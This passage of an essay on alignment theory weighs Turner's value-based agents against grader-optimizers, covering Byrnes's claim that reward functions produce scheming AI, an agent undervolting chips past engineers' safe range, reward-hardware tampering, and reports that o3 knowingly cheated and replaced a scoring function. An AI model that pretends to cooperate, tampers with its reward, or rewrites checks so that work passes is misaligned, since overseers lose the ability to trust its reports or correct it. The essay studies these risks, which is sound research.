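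Turner answers that an agent whose values differ from its designer's isn't searching for places where they differ. A child who prefers mocha to a parent's latte isn't looking for drinks that the parent overrates. If an AI wants something that leaves no room for people, the result may be catastrophic, but Turner regards that as a different problem from the optimizer's curse. Turner also thinks values can differ somewhat without disaster. Of two people obsessed with diamonds, one may prefer pink stones and the other white, but both would make diamonds.

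Shah accepted that losing a few habits needn't ruin a value, but worried more about an agent acquiring a wrong one. Trainers might reward an agent for a picture of a diamond that they mistook for a real one. Or they might reward it for wanting to make pretty, transparent rocks, which produced diamonds in training but could later fill the universe with quartz. Turner's supporters can partly answer this worry by saying that an agent might treat its idea of a diamond as a rough pointer to something real, correct the idea as it learns more, and so come to see fakes as mistakes. But training would have to produce an agent that treats its concepts this way, and the reply includes no method for ensuring that it does.

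Turner proposes starting with a pretrained model and rewarding it for collecting diamonds. Byrnes challenges methods of this kind in more recent work. *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025) criticizes a plan to train AI on real-world signals and let users' feedback adjust the rewards. Byrnes divides the difficulty into two problems, that the rewards may favor something nobody intended and that the AI may learn a different goal from the one the rewards favor.

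*"Behaviorist" RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025) makes the stronger claim that almost every reward function in the research literature would eventually produce an AI that pretends to cooperate while looking for chances to do serious harm. Byrnes argues this mainly about a hypothetical AI that works like a brain, but extends the argument to future language models that get most of their competence from reinforcement learning. If Byrnes is right, an agent that simply wants diamonds could be safe from its own blind spots, but nobody would yet know how to train one.

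### Models of physical systems

For machines, the errors that matter may be in the engineers' model rather than the agent's. Suppose an agent's job is to cut a data center's electricity use. It finds that the chips still give correct answers almost all the time at a lower voltage than the manufacturer specifies. The engineers' safety analysis treats each transistor as a perfect switch, but at the lower voltage some transistors occasionally switch too late. The agent may understand this better than the engineers do. Lowering the voltage takes the chips outside the range where the engineers' analysis holds, but the agent isn't mistaken about anything it values.

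Turner's argument gives such an agent no reason to stay within the engineers' range. The argument applies when the agent itself relies on a faulty model. An agent that wants a glider to fly has good reason to distrust a wing that only a neural network recommends, and to check it with a better simulator. An agent that wants low electricity use has no similar reason to protect a simplification that somebody else made. It would need another reason, such as a rule against exceeding the manufacturer's limits or a preference for keeping the system understandable to people. Uncertainty may also give it a reason to stay within the range, because much of what it knows about chips probably comes from chips running at normal voltages.

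An agent won't necessarily seek out the limits of an engineer's model. It has a reason to cross them only where doing so helps with its goal, and many crossings would be harmless. Lowering the voltage is a harmful case because it happens to reduce reliability as well as save power.

Even a precise requirement covers only the part of the physical world it describes. Wentworth's zero-information condition stops leaks through the radio waves, but the same device might reveal its internal signals through its power consumption. An optimizer can use a physical effect that the mathematics leaves out, even though it can't break the mathematics itself.

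*The Hammer and the Nuke*, an undated online essay, applies this to the hardware that computes an AI's reward. It splits the reward an agent observes into the intended reward and an error caused by tampering. An outside attacker would try to make the error lower the observed reward as much as possible, whereas the agent gains from making the error raise it as much as possible. Training an agent to withstand hostile tampering therefore needn't stop it from tampering in its own favor.

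The essay's remedy is an agent whose actions don't depend on the state of the reward hardware. That condition is too weak, because an agent that always tampers with the hardware would also satisfy it.

### Evidence on the disputed steps

Experiments with reward models and engineering surrogates support step 2 under many but not all conditions. Step 3 is harder to test because it concerns why an agent chooses a plan. The training runs with known loopholes provide little evidence about it, because most of those models had little room to plan.

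Recent agents give some evidence about Turner's distinction. Rogero reports that these agents sometimes ignore instructions not to cheat even while mentioning them in their reasoning. The model o3 told METR that its plan to cheat was not what the user wanted, so it evidently hadn't mistaken cheating for a good way to help. It resembled the boy who wants high ratings more than the boy who wants to work hard.

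In 2022, Turner thought an agent was relatively unlikely to tamper with the process that produces its rewards. The o3 model later replaced a scoring function, which is some evidence against this, although o3 received no reward in that test and may have learned to value passing tests. The distinction between grader-optimizers and other agents still holds, because Turner's advice was to avoid building grader-optimizers, and some recent models rarely cheat.

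All these graders were outside the agent. KataGo comes closer to the agent in the reply to DragonGod, because it searches for moves that its own network rates highly. Self-play still didn't lead it to exploit its misjudgment of rings. But in self-play, when one side overrates a position, its copy on the other side tries to avoid that position, and a planner without an opponent has no such check.

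Researchers therefore don't yet know whether an agent that wants something will exploit errors in its own idea of that thing. They could train agents to collect objects in a simulated world, then look for an easy-to-make fake that the agents accept but never encountered in training. They could give the agents tools for making both the fakes and the real objects, and gradually allow more time for planning. A second group would get the same tools but would aim for a high score from a classifier that also accepts the fakes.

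Turner's account predicts that, as planning time grows, the second group will switch to fakes and the first group will mostly keep making real objects. The planner-as-adversary argument predicts that both groups will switch. The hardest part of the test would be confirming beforehand what the first group wants, because both kinds of agent behave alike until one of them finds a fake.
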